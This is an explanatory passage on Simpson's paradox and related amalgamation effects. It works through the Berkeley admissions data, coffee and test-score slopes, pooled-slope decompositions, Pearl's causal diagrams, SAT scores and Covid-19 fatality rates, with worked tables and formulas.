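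Randomisation doesn't keep every measure of association within the range of the group values. The most important example in medicine is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of recovery for treated people by the odds for untreated people. The odds of recovery are the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering. Suppose a treatment raises men's recovery rate from 50% to 90% and women's from 10% to 50%. The odds ratio is 9 for each sex. With equal numbers of men and women in each arm, the pooled recovery rates are 70% with treatment and 30% without, which give an odds ratio of 5.4. The difference in recovery rates is 40 points for each sex and overall, so the discrepancy comes from the odds ratio itself, not from an imbalance between the arms.

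### Admissions at Berkeley

For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the 4,321 women. The gap was too large to be plausibly due to chance. In a 1975 article in *Science*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell compared men and women within departments, because each department chose its own students. The table shows the six largest departments.

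| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Departments A and B admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. About half of the men applied to one of these two, compared with 7% of the women. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

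Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, adjusted for men and women applying to departments in different proportions by weighting each department's admission rates for both sexes by its total number of applicants. The weighted admission rate was 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that four-point difference comes from department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's. The differences in the other five departments almost cancel out.

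The Berkeley admissions data don't meet the strict definition of Simpson's paradox, although they are often cited as a textbook case. Departments C and E admitted a smaller share of women than of men, so the pooled trend doesn't reverse in every department. The data are an amalgamation paradox, because the women's rate minus the men's is −15 points when pooled, which is outside the range of −4 to +20 points across the six departments.

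Bickel and colleagues found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women across the whole university. Of 85 departments, four were significantly biased against women and six against men. These figures alone can't prove or rule out discrimination, because they don't measure the applicants' qualifications.

People struggle to interpret this kind of data even with help. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes five experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, who gave participants a similar story about a fictional university. Participants could correctly report that one school was harder to get into, that more women applied to it, and that women did better within each school. They still concluded from the overall rates that the university discriminated against women.

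### Reversed slopes

Pooling can also reverse a slope when the predictor is a quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an invented example, in a figure adapted from Kievit and colleagues. Several people take an intelligence test repeatedly after drinking different amounts of coffee. Coffee makes each person slightly more nervous and so lowers their score, but people with more education drink more coffee and also score higher.

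Three people with three tests each are enough to show the effect.

| Person | Cups of coffee | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0, 1, 2 | 92, 90, 88 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4 | 102, 100, 98 |
| Cara | 4, 5, 6 | 112, 110, 108 |

Each person scores 2 points lower for every extra cup, so the within-group slope is −2 (each person counts as a group here). The between-group slope is +5, because Ben averages two more cups and 10 more points than Ann, and Cara exceeds Ben by the same amounts. A least-squares line through all nine points rises by 3.6 points per cup, so someone who relied on it to raise their score would drink more coffee and score lower.

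A scatterplot of data like these may reveal the reversal, since each person's points form a separate downward-sloping cluster. The reversal is harder to see when there are thousands of people with a few observations each, as in most records of online behaviour.

### Who is left in the data

In studies that follow people over time, the mix of people can change as some drop out. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes a case from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website where the asker can accept one answer as the best. The researchers divided each user's activity into sessions, or runs of answers without a long break. In the pooled data, answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted, as if users improved with practice. Among sessions of the same length, later answers were less likely to be accepted, which suggests that users got tired or careless.

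This happens because users who had longer sessions also wrote better answers. Suppose half of all sessions contain one answer, which has a 30% chance of acceptance. The other half contain two answers, with a 44% chance for the first and 40% for the second. Over all sessions, 37% of first answers and 40% of second answers are accepted. The pooled rate rises even though nobody improved, because the weaker users stopped after one answer.

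Lerman proposes a shuffle test for such cases. For Stack Exchange, the researchers randomly rearranged the time gaps between each user's answers, which changed where sessions began and ended. An answer's position in these artificial sessions should have had no effect on its quality. The pooled shuffled data still had the upward trend, so the mix of users alone could produce it. When the researchers split the shuffled data by session length, the trends largely disappeared. The mix was therefore unlikely to explain the decline they had found when they split the real data in the same way.

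Lerman reports similar reversals on other sites:

- Facebook users seemed to spend more time on each item as a session went on, but within sessions of the same length they sped up. People with long sessions spent longer on each item throughout.
- Twitter users who had seen a link many times seemed less likely to share it. After the researchers grouped users by how many accounts they followed, each extra exposure made sharing more likely. People who follow many accounts see more repeats, but they respond less to any one of them.
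- The average comment on Reddit became shorter over the years, while comments became longer among users who had joined in the same year.

### How common is it?

Pavlides and Perlman estimated how often reversals occur in random tables with two treatments, two outcomes and two groups. When every possible set of proportions was equally likely, about 1.67% of the tables showed a full reversal (the exact probability is 1 in 60).

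The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this figure as a sign that the paradox should be infrequent, but Kievit and colleagues find it worryingly high, since published reports of reversals are much rarer than one in 60 comparable datasets. They suspect that many cases go unnoticed, though they accept that a simulation can't settle how common reversals are in published research.

The figure is a poor guide to real data because real tables aren't drawn evenly from all possible tables, and because researchers can split the same data in many ways, such as by sex, age, region or income. If each of 20 splits had an independent chance of 1 in 60, at least one would show a reversal 29% of the time. Pearl argues that additional factors can reverse any statistical relationship, and further factors can reverse it again. For example, students who smoke might have higher grades overall, lower grades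 within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income.

Searches of real data have found very different numbers of reversals. Downey (2021), in *In Search Of*, looked for them in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. Pairing 119 questions with one another and splitting respondents by 12 attributes gave 84,118 combinations. About 600 of these caused computing errors, and only 19 of the rest showed a reversal. Most of the 19 involved trends so weak that they were probably noise.

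A few of the reversals in the survey had a convincing explanation. For example, among men and among women, those who prayed more often were less likely to support a gun control law, but overall, people who prayed more were more likely to support it. Women supported the law more than men did and also prayed more, so the groups that prayed most were mainly female. Downey concluded that the reversals were rare and not useful for learning about the world, except as a warning that an analysis doesn't fit its question.

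In *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox in Multidimensional Data*, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2026) searched larger tables automatically and found far more reversals. They compared pairs of groups within every subpopulation that the recorded attributes could define. In Irish loan data, for example, applications for moving costs had a higher overall approval rate than applications for houses (22.2% compared with 20.0%), but house applications had the higher rate in four of the five regions and the same rate in the fifth.

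Many of these reversals duplicate each other. If a table records both the name and the code of each region, any reversal that appears when analysts split by name will also appear when they split by code. Two descriptions can also pick out the same people. Yang and colleagues treat such reversals as redundant and group them together. The longer preprint, *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025), gives the counts for four datasets.

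| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Reversals | After merging duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 48,842 | 8 | 3,880 | 3,460 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 22 | 6,878 | 4,931 |
| Loans | about 3 million | 12 | 18,330 | 16,293 |
| Diabetes | 253,681 | 35 | 1,464,250 | 1,065,189 |

The diabetes table contains more reversals than people, even after merging. This is possible because the number of subpopulations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The counts don't show how often reversals occur, because they leave out the number of comparisons without one. The search also accepts ties within groups, as in the loan example, and many of the subpopulations are small.

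Yang and colleagues tested how fragile each reversal was by randomly changing 5% of the outcomes behind it and checking whether it remained, 10,000 times. They counted a reversal as robust if it remained in at least 95% of the trials. The share of robust reversals rose as they excluded smaller subpopulations, so a reversal found among only a few people is weak evidence of a real pattern.

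## How far does the comparison with Simpson's paradox hold?

Hedging and Simpson's paradox can both appear when researchers fit one line to groups that differ. A single formula for the line's slope covers both effects, but they come from different parts of the data. Hedging occurs when the within-group slopes differ, and Simpson's paradox occurs when an opposite between-group slope outweighs them.

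### Splitting the slope

A least-squares slope is the covariance of the predictor and the outcome, divided by the predictor's variance. The covariance is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means, so it is positive when they tend to rise together.

Each deviation has a within-group part and a between-group part. Staff at the commuting firm live 7.5 km away on average, and the cyclists among them live 5 km away on average. A cyclist who lives 6 km away is 1 km above the cyclists' average, which is 2.5 km below the firm's average, so the total deviation is −1.5 km. Travel times split in the same way. Multiplying a person's deviation in distance by their deviation in time therefore gives four products. The two that mix a within-group part with a between-group part average out to zero, because deviations from a group's own average cancel within the group. So the covariance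 is the sum of a within-group and a between-group covariance, and the variance of the predictor splits in the same way.

Suppose group g contains a share $p_g$ of the people and has a predictor variance of $V_g$ and a slope of $\beta_g$. Let B be the variance of the groups' average predictor values, weighted by group size, and let $\beta_B$ be the between-group slope. If V is the total variance of the predictor, then

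$$\text{pooled slope} = \sum_g \frac{p_g V_g}{V}\,\beta_g + \frac{B}{V}\,\beta_B.$$

The weights are shares of the total variation in the predictor, so they add up to 1. In *A Unified Theory of Scale*, Huang (2026) proves a version that combines the within-group slopes into one weighted average. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) shows geometrically that the pooled slope always lies between that average and the between-group slope. In the coffee example, differences between people account for four fifths of the variation in coffee, so the pooled slope is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 5 = 3.6.

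The iris data, a standard dataset of 50 flowers from each of three species, contain a real reversal. *Elliptical Insights* uses them to compare the length and width of the sepals, the leaf-like parts beneath the petals. Within species, sepal length rises by about 0.80 cm on average for each extra centimetre of width. Across the species averages, it falls by 1.76 cm for each extra centimetre. About 40% of the variation in width is between species, so the pooled slope is 0.60 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 1.76, or about −0.22.

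The pooled slope differs from the average within-group slope $\beta_W$ by

$$\frac{B}{V}\,(\beta_B - \beta_W).$$

*DIRECT* (2026), a paper on how visual features affect an audience's response, notes that this gap is zero only if the groups have the same average predictor value or the two slopes are equal. It credits the underlying decomposition to the economist Yair Mundlak's 1978 work.

### Four combinations

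The table shows what can happen to the pooled slope, depending on whether the groups have the same slope and the same average predictor value.

| Within-group slopes | Same average predictor | Different average predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Pooled slope equals the shared slope | Pooled slope can reverse (coffee and test scores) |
| Different | Pooled slope is a compromise and can't oppose every group (music in the office) | Compromise and reversal can occur together (commuters) |

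In the commuter example, changing the spread of distances within each group can reverse the sign of the pooled slope, even if both groups keep the same average distance, average time and slope. Cyclists and drivers have slopes of 4 and 1 minutes per kilometre, while the between-group slope is −1. The groups' average distances are 5 km apart, which gives a between-group variance of 6.25. If distances have a standard deviation of 1 km within each group, the pooled slope is (1 × 2.5 − 6.25)/7.25, or about −0.5 minutes per kilometre. If the standard deviation is 2 km, the pooled slope is about +0.4.

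The table covers only slopes, and a model can lose predictive power even when its slope is right. If half the drivers park at the door and half park ten minutes' walk away, a pooled line can have the correct slope of 1 but lie five minutes from each group, midway between them.

The division into within-group and between-group parts also depends on which groups the analyst chooses. Huang simulated a map on which two variables had a correlation of 0.35, divided it into 400 small units, and joined these into 20 connected zones in different ways. The zone averages had a correlation of 0.66 with one set of compact zones, and −0.95 with zones that a computer search drew to make the correlation as low as possible. A between-group trend may therefore depend more on how someone drew the groups than on the people or places in them.

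### A line with the wrong sign that predicts well

Suppose that two groups of equal size have their averages at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). Within each group, x has a variance of 1, y falls by 0.5 for each unit of x, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The line through the two averages has a slope of 1. The variance of x is 1 within groups and 4 between them, so

$$\text{pooled slope} = \tfrac{1}{5}(-0.5) + \tfrac{4}{5}(1) = 0.7.$$

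The pooled line has an R² of 0.54, even though its slope has the wrong sign for both groups. The next table compares its mean squared error with that of other predictions. It also includes the half-and-half office, where the groups' slopes were +1 and −1.

| Prediction | Office | Reversed example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| Pooled line | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| Group's average | 1.25 | 0.5 |
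| Group's own line | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the reversed example, x predicts y well because someone with a high x probably belongs to the group with the high average y. Once the group is known, the pooled line has four times the error of guessing the group's average. In the office example, volume doesn't indicate which group someone belongs to, and the pooled line predicts nothing.

Least squares gives a slope with the wrong sign here because a slope with the right sign would produce a larger error. A line with a slope of −0.5 through the overall average would miss each group's average by 3, for a mean squared error of 9.25, about twice the error from ignoring x altogether.

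A curve would do better than either line. If x is normally distributed within each group, the best prediction from x alone is

$$-0.5x + 3\tanh(2x),$$

which falls, rises steeply through the gap between the groups, and falls again. Its mean squared error is about 0.87, for an R² of 0.81, and it slopes downward at the x values of about 85% of people. A flexible model could therefore recover the right sign for most people without knowing their group, because the groups barely overlap. In the office they overlap completely, so no curve would help.

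A pooled line whose slope has the wrong sign doesn't always predict well. The one for the iris flowers explains only 1.4% of the variance in sepal length.

### Does hedging count as Simpson's paradox?

Researchers use the name "Simpson's paradox" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from causal interaction, where a cause's effect depends on the circumstances. For example, swallowing an acid poison usually kills, unless the person has also swallowed a neutralising alkali. In the paradox, by contrast, the association in every group differs from the one in the whole population. Causal heterogeneity "does not by itself lead to the paradox", because the grouping must also be related to the supposed cause.

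*De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) lists two causes of the paradox, confounding and heterogeneous effects. In the heterogeneous case, some groups' associations agree with the pooled trend while others oppose it. The lung cancer trial would fit this description but not the encyclopedia's definition.

This disagreement is mostly about words, because the formula gives the same answer under both definitions. The narrower definition seems more useful because the two problems need different solutions, and Teng and Lin's algorithm handles them separately. In one of their examples, participants in a job training programme earned less than non-participants overall, but participants earned more when Black and non-Black people were each considered separately. Black people had lower incomes on average and were more likely to join. The algorithm corrects for this imbalance by splitting the data into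 groups where participants and non-participants are comparable. It then searches within those groups for people who would do best with different treatments, such as older people whom the programme helps and younger people whom it doesn't.

The two problems can also overlap. In some of Elwert and Winship's simulations, differences in effects created confounding even though the hidden groups had the same average on every variable.

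Philosophers have also disagreed about whether an average over different effects is a causal effect. Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober called it a "sorry excuse for a causal concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends average effects, though its *Notes to Simpson's Paradox* concede that they may be of limited use for predicting how one person will respond. There is less reason to call the reversed slope of 0.7 a causal effect than such an average, because no weighted average of two slopes of −0.5 can equal 0.7.

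### Is a reversal a sign of a bad model?

The economist Aris Spanos argues in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) that many apparent reversals involve an untrustworthy pooled result. He recommends testing each model's statistical assumptions before comparing their slopes. For a regression, the assumptions are that the errors are normally distributed with constant variance, the relation is a straight line, the cases are independent, and the parameters stay the same throughout the data. If the pooled model fails these tests, he sees no genuine pooled trend for the groups to reverse.

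Spanos's example has 100 working people aged 30 to 40. In the pooled data, income falls by \$474 for each extra year of schooling, a statistically significant result. Among the 50 men it rises by \$409 a year, and among the 50 women by \$675. When Spanos ordered the residuals by sex, they shifted from positive for the men to negative for the women, so the pooled model was systematically wrong about both. Adding sex to the model changed the slope to +\$501.

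Spanos doesn't attribute every reversal to a bad model. Suppose three variables, each with a variance of 1, follow a joint normal distribution. The outcome has a correlation of 0.5 with x and 0.7 with z, and x and z have a correlation of 0.8. The slope on x is +0.5 when the model omits z and −0.17 when it includes z. The sign changes because 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 is larger than 0.5. Both models satisfy their assumptions, so he accepts this reversal as trustworthy.

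The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a 2021 version of his argument depends on treating sex as a fixed way of ordering the data, not as a random variable like income. It adds that if a difference between group averages were enough to make a model misspecified, this would seem to rule out genuine effect heterogeneity.

Checking the assumptions would catch some reversals but not others. In the example with two groups, a plot of the residuals would show the bends that the straight line misses. If there were instead a great many small groups, with averages normally distributed along the same line and with the same variance, the points would merge into one elliptical cloud. The pooled slope would still be 0.7, the R² 0.54 and the slope in every group −0.5, but the pooled data would satisfy all the assumptions if each person were sampled independently. Sorting the residuals by group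 would reveal the problem, but that requires already having the right groups in mind.

The same checks can detect hedging even when there is no reversal. In the 70/30 office, the scatter around the pooled line widens at extreme volumes, which violates the assumption of even scatter.

### Odds ratios that shrink

Pooling can also weaken an odds ratio when the groups have identical odds ratios and the same share of each group receives the treatment. In the previous section's example, the odds ratio was 9 for men and for women but 5.4 for both together. The weakening is neither a compromise between different group effects nor a reversal.

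The odds ratio falls because pooling averages the recovery rates, and the odds are not proportional to the rates. A 40-point difference in recovery rates gives a smaller odds ratio when centred on 50%, as in the pooled data, than when closer to 0% or 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1987 example by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland in which pooling halves an odds ratio that is the same in every group.

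Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible for this reason. Under balanced assignment, the pooled odds ratio can't make a helpful treatment look harmful, because the treated group's average recovery rate stays higher. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, therefore place such cases under the broader amalgamation paradox, since the pooled value falls outside the range of the group values.

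Both odds ratios are correct. The figure of 9 compares treated and untreated people of the same sex, while 5.4 compares the treated and untreated populations. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999) stress the importance of distinguishing non-collapsibility from confounding, but researchers often call a variable a confounder if adding it to a model changes the estimated effect. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) show that this test can fail because an odds ratio can change without confounding. The problem affects logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, because its coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios. Adding a strong predictor of the outcome can make the coefficient for a treatment larger even if the treatment was assigned at random.

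### Where the comparison misleads

Hedging and reversal both occur because the pooled model lacks information about the groups, but the same information doesn't always fix both. In the reversed example, giving each group its own intercept is enough. The slope becomes −0.5 and the mean squared error falls from 2.05 to 0.25. In the half-and-half office, separate intercepts would change nothing because the groups have the same averages. The model needs a separate slope for each group.

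Random assignment also affects the two examples differently. Suppose an experimenter set x at random, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and the slope of −0.5 is the true effect of x on y. The pooled slope would then match the true effect, but R² would fall from 0.54 to 0.03, because x would no longer help predict group membership. In the office example, random assignment would change neither the slope nor R², because both groups already hear the same range of volumes.

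The comparison is most misleading when someone wants to predict the effect of changing the predictor. If the slopes within the 70/30 office's groups are causal, the pooled slope of 0.4 correctly predicts the average gain from turning up the volume by one unit, although it is wrong for every individual. In the reversed example, raising everyone's x by one unit would lower each person's y by 0.5, but the pooled line predicts a rise of 0.7.

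## Should you trust the pooled figures or the split ones?

You can't tell from the numbers alone whether to trust the pooled figures or the split ones. Pearl illustrates this with invented results for 80 patients, half of whom took a drug.

| Patients who recovered | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

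Overall, patients who took the drug recovered more often, but men and women each recovered less often with it than without it. The split figures are the right guide here, so a doctor shouldn't prescribe the drug. Men recover more often than women whether or not they take it, and three quarters of the people who took it were men.

Now suppose that the first row shows patients whose blood pressure was normal after treatment, and the second row patients whose blood pressure was low. The drug works partly by raising low blood pressure, so 30 of the 40 people who took it ended up in the normal group, compared with 10 of the 40 who didn't. If the treated and untreated patients were alike to begin with, the pooled figures are right. The drug's side effects lower the recovery rate by 10 points in each group, but the drug also moves half the patients who take it into the normal group, where the recovery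 rate is 40 points higher. That move adds 20 points, so the drug raises the overall recovery rate by 10 points and a doctor should prescribe it.

Simpson noticed in 1951 that the sensible reading depends on the story behind the data. According to Pearl, nobody pursued this until 1981, when Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed that the same table could require opposite decisions, depending on the story.

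### Causal diagrams and the back-door criterion

A causal diagram shows a story as variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In the first story, sex has arrows to both drug and recovery, and the drug has an arrow to recovery. In the second, the drug has arrows to blood pressure and recovery, and blood pressure has an arrow to recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that statistics can't distinguish these two structures, because either could produce any data the other could. The arrows have to come from knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that drugs don't change a patient's sex.

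The aim is to learn what would happen if someone set the treatment from outside, as a coin toss does in a randomised trial. Setting it this way would remove every arrow into the treatment in the causal diagram. Statisticians write the recovery rate under such an intervention as P(recovery | do(drug)), and the rate among people who happened to take the drug as P(recovery | drug).

The two rates can differ because of back-door paths. A path is any chain of arrows linking treatment and outcome, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into the treatment. In the first story, drug ← sex → recovery is a back-door path, and it creates an association between drug and recovery even if the drug does nothing.

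Splitting the data by a variable can close a path or open one:

- If the variable is a common cause on the path, like sex, or a link in a chain of causes, splitting by it closes the path.
- If two arrows on the path meet at the variable, the path is already closed, and splitting by the variable opens it. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if at least one landed tails and the first landed heads, the second must be tails.

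The back-door criterion says that a set of variables is sufficient for estimating an effect if none of them is an effect of the treatment and together they close every back-door path. The analyst then compares treated and untreated people within each group z and averages the results using the adjustment formula:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

The weights P(z) are the groups' shares of the whole population, so they are the same for both treatments. Half of Pearl's patients are men, which gives

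$$\text{drug: } 0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 40\%, \qquad \text{no drug: } 0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 50\%.$$

Blood pressure fails the first condition because the drug affects it. The second story has no back-door paths, so the pooled difference is the drug's effect without any adjustment.

Splitting the data by a variable can introduce bias even if that variable came before the treatment. Suppose that wealthier people are more likely to take a drug and to join a gym, while fitter people are more likely to join a gym and to recover. Even if people joined the gym before taking the drug, splitting by membership opens the path drug ← wealth → gym ← fitness → recovery, which is closed in the pooled data. Among gym members, those who aren't wealthy are more likely to be fit, so the split makes the drug look worse than it is.

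Doctors often raise a dose until the drug works, so the patients who respond least get the largest doses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how larger doses can then accompany weaker effects, although a larger dose would have a stronger effect on any one patient. This pattern can mislead because a common cause, the patient's sensitivity to the drug, influences both the dose and the response.

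If nobody recorded the common cause, the pooled and split figures may both be wrong. Pearl suggests testing the criterion with a game. One player simulates data, and another, who sees only the diagram, guesses which table will match a simulated randomised trial. The game can confirm that the criterion works when the diagram is right, but not that a diagram describes the real world.

### Birth control pills and thrombosis

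A mediator is a variable that lies between a cause and its effect, like blood pressure in the second story. A standard example, published by Germund Hesslow in 1976, concerns birth control pills and blood clots (thrombosis). The pill promotes clots through a chemical in the blood, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that among women who don't become pregnant, thrombosis affects 4 in 10,000 who take the pill and 2 in 10,000 who don't. Among women who do become pregnant, the figures are 22 with the pill and 20 without. If 2% of women on the pill become pregnant and 30% of other women do, the overall rates are 4.4 per 10,000 with the pill and 7.4 without. The pill raises the risk in both groups but lowers it overall.

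If pill use and thrombosis have no common causes, the pooled rates show whether going on the pill makes thrombosis more likely. Splitting by pregnancy would hide the part of the pill's effect on thrombosis that comes from preventing pregnancy. However, the increase within groups is more relevant to a woman choosing between the pill and an equally effective method without hormones, because her chance of pregnancy is the same either way.

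### Test scores that rise while every group's average falls

The SAT is a US college admission test. The table shows verbal scores by students' average school grades. *Monotone regrouping, regression, and Simpson's Paradox* (Rinott and Tam, 2003) uses the data as its motivating example.

| School grade | Average score, 1992 | Average score, 2002 | Share of students, 1992 | Share of students, 2002 |
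|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 619 | 607 | 5% | 7% |
| A | 575 | 565 | 12% | 17% |
| A− | 546 | 538 | 14% | 17% |
| B | 486 | 479 | 52% | 47% |
| C | 434 | 424 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 501 | 516 | 100% | 100% |

The overall average rose by 15 points while the average in every grade band fell. Grade inflation can explain the falls. Suppose three B students score 400, 500 and 600, and two A students score 700 and 800. If the school gives the best B student an A instead, the B average falls from 500 to 450 and the A average from 750 to 700, although nobody's score has changed. Rinott and Tam showed that such a pattern is natural under fairly general conditions.

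Someone asking whether students' scores improved should therefore not compare students with the same grades, because a grade in 2002 didn't mean the same thing as in 1992.

The verbal totals don't quite fit the rest of the table. Weighting the band averages by their shares gives a rise from about 503 to 507, so the totals may cover different students or a different part of the test. Similar figures for mathematics, from Wainer's (1999) magazine column *Simpson's Paradox*, are internally consistent. The overall average rose from 504 to 514 between 1988 and 1998, while the average in every grade band fell by 2 to 4 points.

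Splitting is more useful when students don't move between groups. Wainer (1986) found in *Minority Contributions to the Sat Score Turnaround* that, in an earlier period, SAT scores rose by 8 points among white students and 15 among non-white students, but by only 7 overall. The overall gain was smaller than either group's because the lower-scoring group had become a larger share of test takers, so the split figures show more clearly how each group's scores had changed.

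### Covid-19 in Italy and China

Early in the pandemic, a confirmed case of Covid-19 was more likely to end in death in Italy than in China. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares Chinese data from 17 February 2020 with Italian data from 9 March. The table combines the paper's age groups under 50.

| Age | Deaths per case, Italy | Deaths per case, China | Share of cases, Italy | Share of cases, China |
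|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 22% | 46% |
| 50–59 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 18% | 22% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18% | 19% |
| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 22% | 9% |
| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 19% | 3% |
| All | 4.4% | 2.3% | 100% | 100% |

Italy had a lower case fatality rate than China in every ten-year age group except the youngest, where neither country had recorded a death. Italy's overall rate was higher because about 60% of its cases were in people aged 60 or over, compared with 31% in China.

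Age is a mediator here, because the country influences how old its cases are. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use each figure to answer a different question. The overall rates compare the two countries' outcomes, including the effect of age. Applying Italy's age-specific rates to China's mix of ages compares how well the countries did with similar patients, and gives about 1.5% instead of 2.3%. Applying China's rates to Italy's mix gives about 5.6%, which shows how much the older patients mattered.

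Italy's advantage at a given age soon disappeared. With China's mix of ages applied to both countries, Italy began to fare worse than China in mid-March, around the time of reports that hospitals in northern Italy were close to collapse. By late May, Italy's overall rate was 11.4 percentage points higher than China's.

All these figures cover only confirmed cases, so they don't measure how dangerous an infection was. Countries that tested mainly very ill people missed many mild cases. On the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship where most people were tested, about half of the 619 detected cases had no symptoms. Deaths also lag behind diagnoses, so Italy's rates in early March may have been too low because its outbreak was newer.

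Split figures are sometimes the right ones even when the variable you split on is a mediator. In American data from June 2020, white people made up 35% of Covid-19 cases and about half of deaths, but a smaller share of deaths than of cases in every age group above the youngest. Mackenzie (2020), in *Race, COVID Mortality, and Simpson's Paradox*, points out that the causal diagram is the same as for a drug that acts through blood pressure, with age as the mediator instead. But to judge whether a health system treats ethnic groups unequally, people want to compare patients of the same age. Mackenzie reads the split figures as evidence of discrimination, although half of the cases had no recorded race or ethnicity.

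The same reasoning justifies comparing men and women within departments at Berkeley. Sex may influence which department someone applies to, but the question was whether departments treated male and female applicants differently.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

A pooled figure can give the best prediction even when it is a bad guide to decisions. If we learn only that one of Pearl's patients took the drug, the best estimate of their chance of recovery is 50%, compared with 40% for someone who didn't. The estimate is higher because taking the drug is evidence that the patient is a man, and men recover more often. But giving a patient the drug doesn't make them more likely to be a man. A doctor who relied on the pooled figures for patients of unknown sex would prescribe them the drug while withholding it from known men and known women, which Novick called ridiculous.

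Wainer gives a similar contrast for the mathematics scores of 13- and 14-year-olds in 1992. Nebraska's average was 277 and New Jersey's was 271, but white, Black and other pupils each scored higher on average in New Jersey. An employer looking for a state with many good mathematicians could use the overall averages. Wainer argues that parents choosing a state for their child's schooling should prefer the averages for each group. This assumes that New Jersey's leads of 1 to 6 points within the groups reflect its schools and not other differences between families.

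Statisticians debated these issues in *The American Statistician* in 2014. Timothy Armistead objected to Pearl's rule against splitting by variables such as blood pressure, arguing that they can carry useful information whether or not they are causes. Christensen (2014), in *Comment*, agreed that such variables can be of interest but treated the problem as one of prediction. People can base a choice only on what they know when they make it. A doctor may know a patient's sex before prescribing, but not what the patient's blood pressure will be afterwards.

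Christensen also noticed that every group in the table contains a multiple of ten patients, which suggests that researchers fixed the group sizes. In that case, the three-to-one ratio of men to women on the drug reflects the study's design, and the pooled 50% may be wrong even as a prediction for patients elsewhere. For a patient of unknown sex, Christensen would weight the results for men and women by their shares of the population. This gives 40% with the drug and 50% without, the same figures as the adjustment formula.

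Christensen thinks it unsafe to infer causes without a randomised experiment and cares more about getting predictions right. Pearl later complained that nobody else in the debate had offered a method for deciding which table shows whether a treatment helps. His complaint has some merit, because weighting each group by its share of the population is right only if taking the drug doesn't change which group a patient belongs to, and that is a causal assumption.

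### Why do reversals surprise people?

Pearl's explanation starts from the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage stated in 1954. If you would prefer one option whether or not some event happens, you should also prefer it when you don't know whether the event will happen. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property whichever party wins an election, so he should buy it now.

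Colin Blyth argued in 1972 that Simpson's paradox is a counterexample to the sure-thing principle. Given Pearl's table, you would rather bet on the recovery of an untreated patient than a treated one if you know that both are men or that both are women. But if you don't know their sex, you would rather bet on the treated patient.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out that the businessman in Savage's example might reasonably wait until after the election if buying the property would help a candidate he dislikes. Jeffrey therefore limited the principle to cases where the choice and the event are statistically independent. Pearl requires only that the choice doesn't affect the event. In his version, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the groups' shares of the population. The overall effect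 is then an average of the group effects with fixed weights, so it can't have the opposite sign to all of them.

According to Pearl, people read "patients on the drug recover more often" as "the drug helps patients recover." A reversal is impossible under that reading, so they are surprised because they apply sound causal reasoning to figures that don't describe effects. He argues this also explains why the surprise persists, whereas people soon get used to other oddities of arithmetic.

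Bandyopadhyay, Greenwood and colleagues, in *Simpson’s Paradox and Causality*, reply that causes matter only for deciding what to do about a reversal. Their example is two bags of marbles:

| Red marbles | Bag 1 | Bag 2 | Both bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 180 of 200 (90%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
| Small | 480 of 600 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |

The reversal is surprising even though size doesn't cause colour. On this account, people wrongly assume that if one ratio is larger than another in every group, it must still be larger when the groups are combined. In a survey of university students, only 12% correctly answered that it need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this account shows that people make a mistake but doesn't explain which valid form of reasoning they are misapplying.

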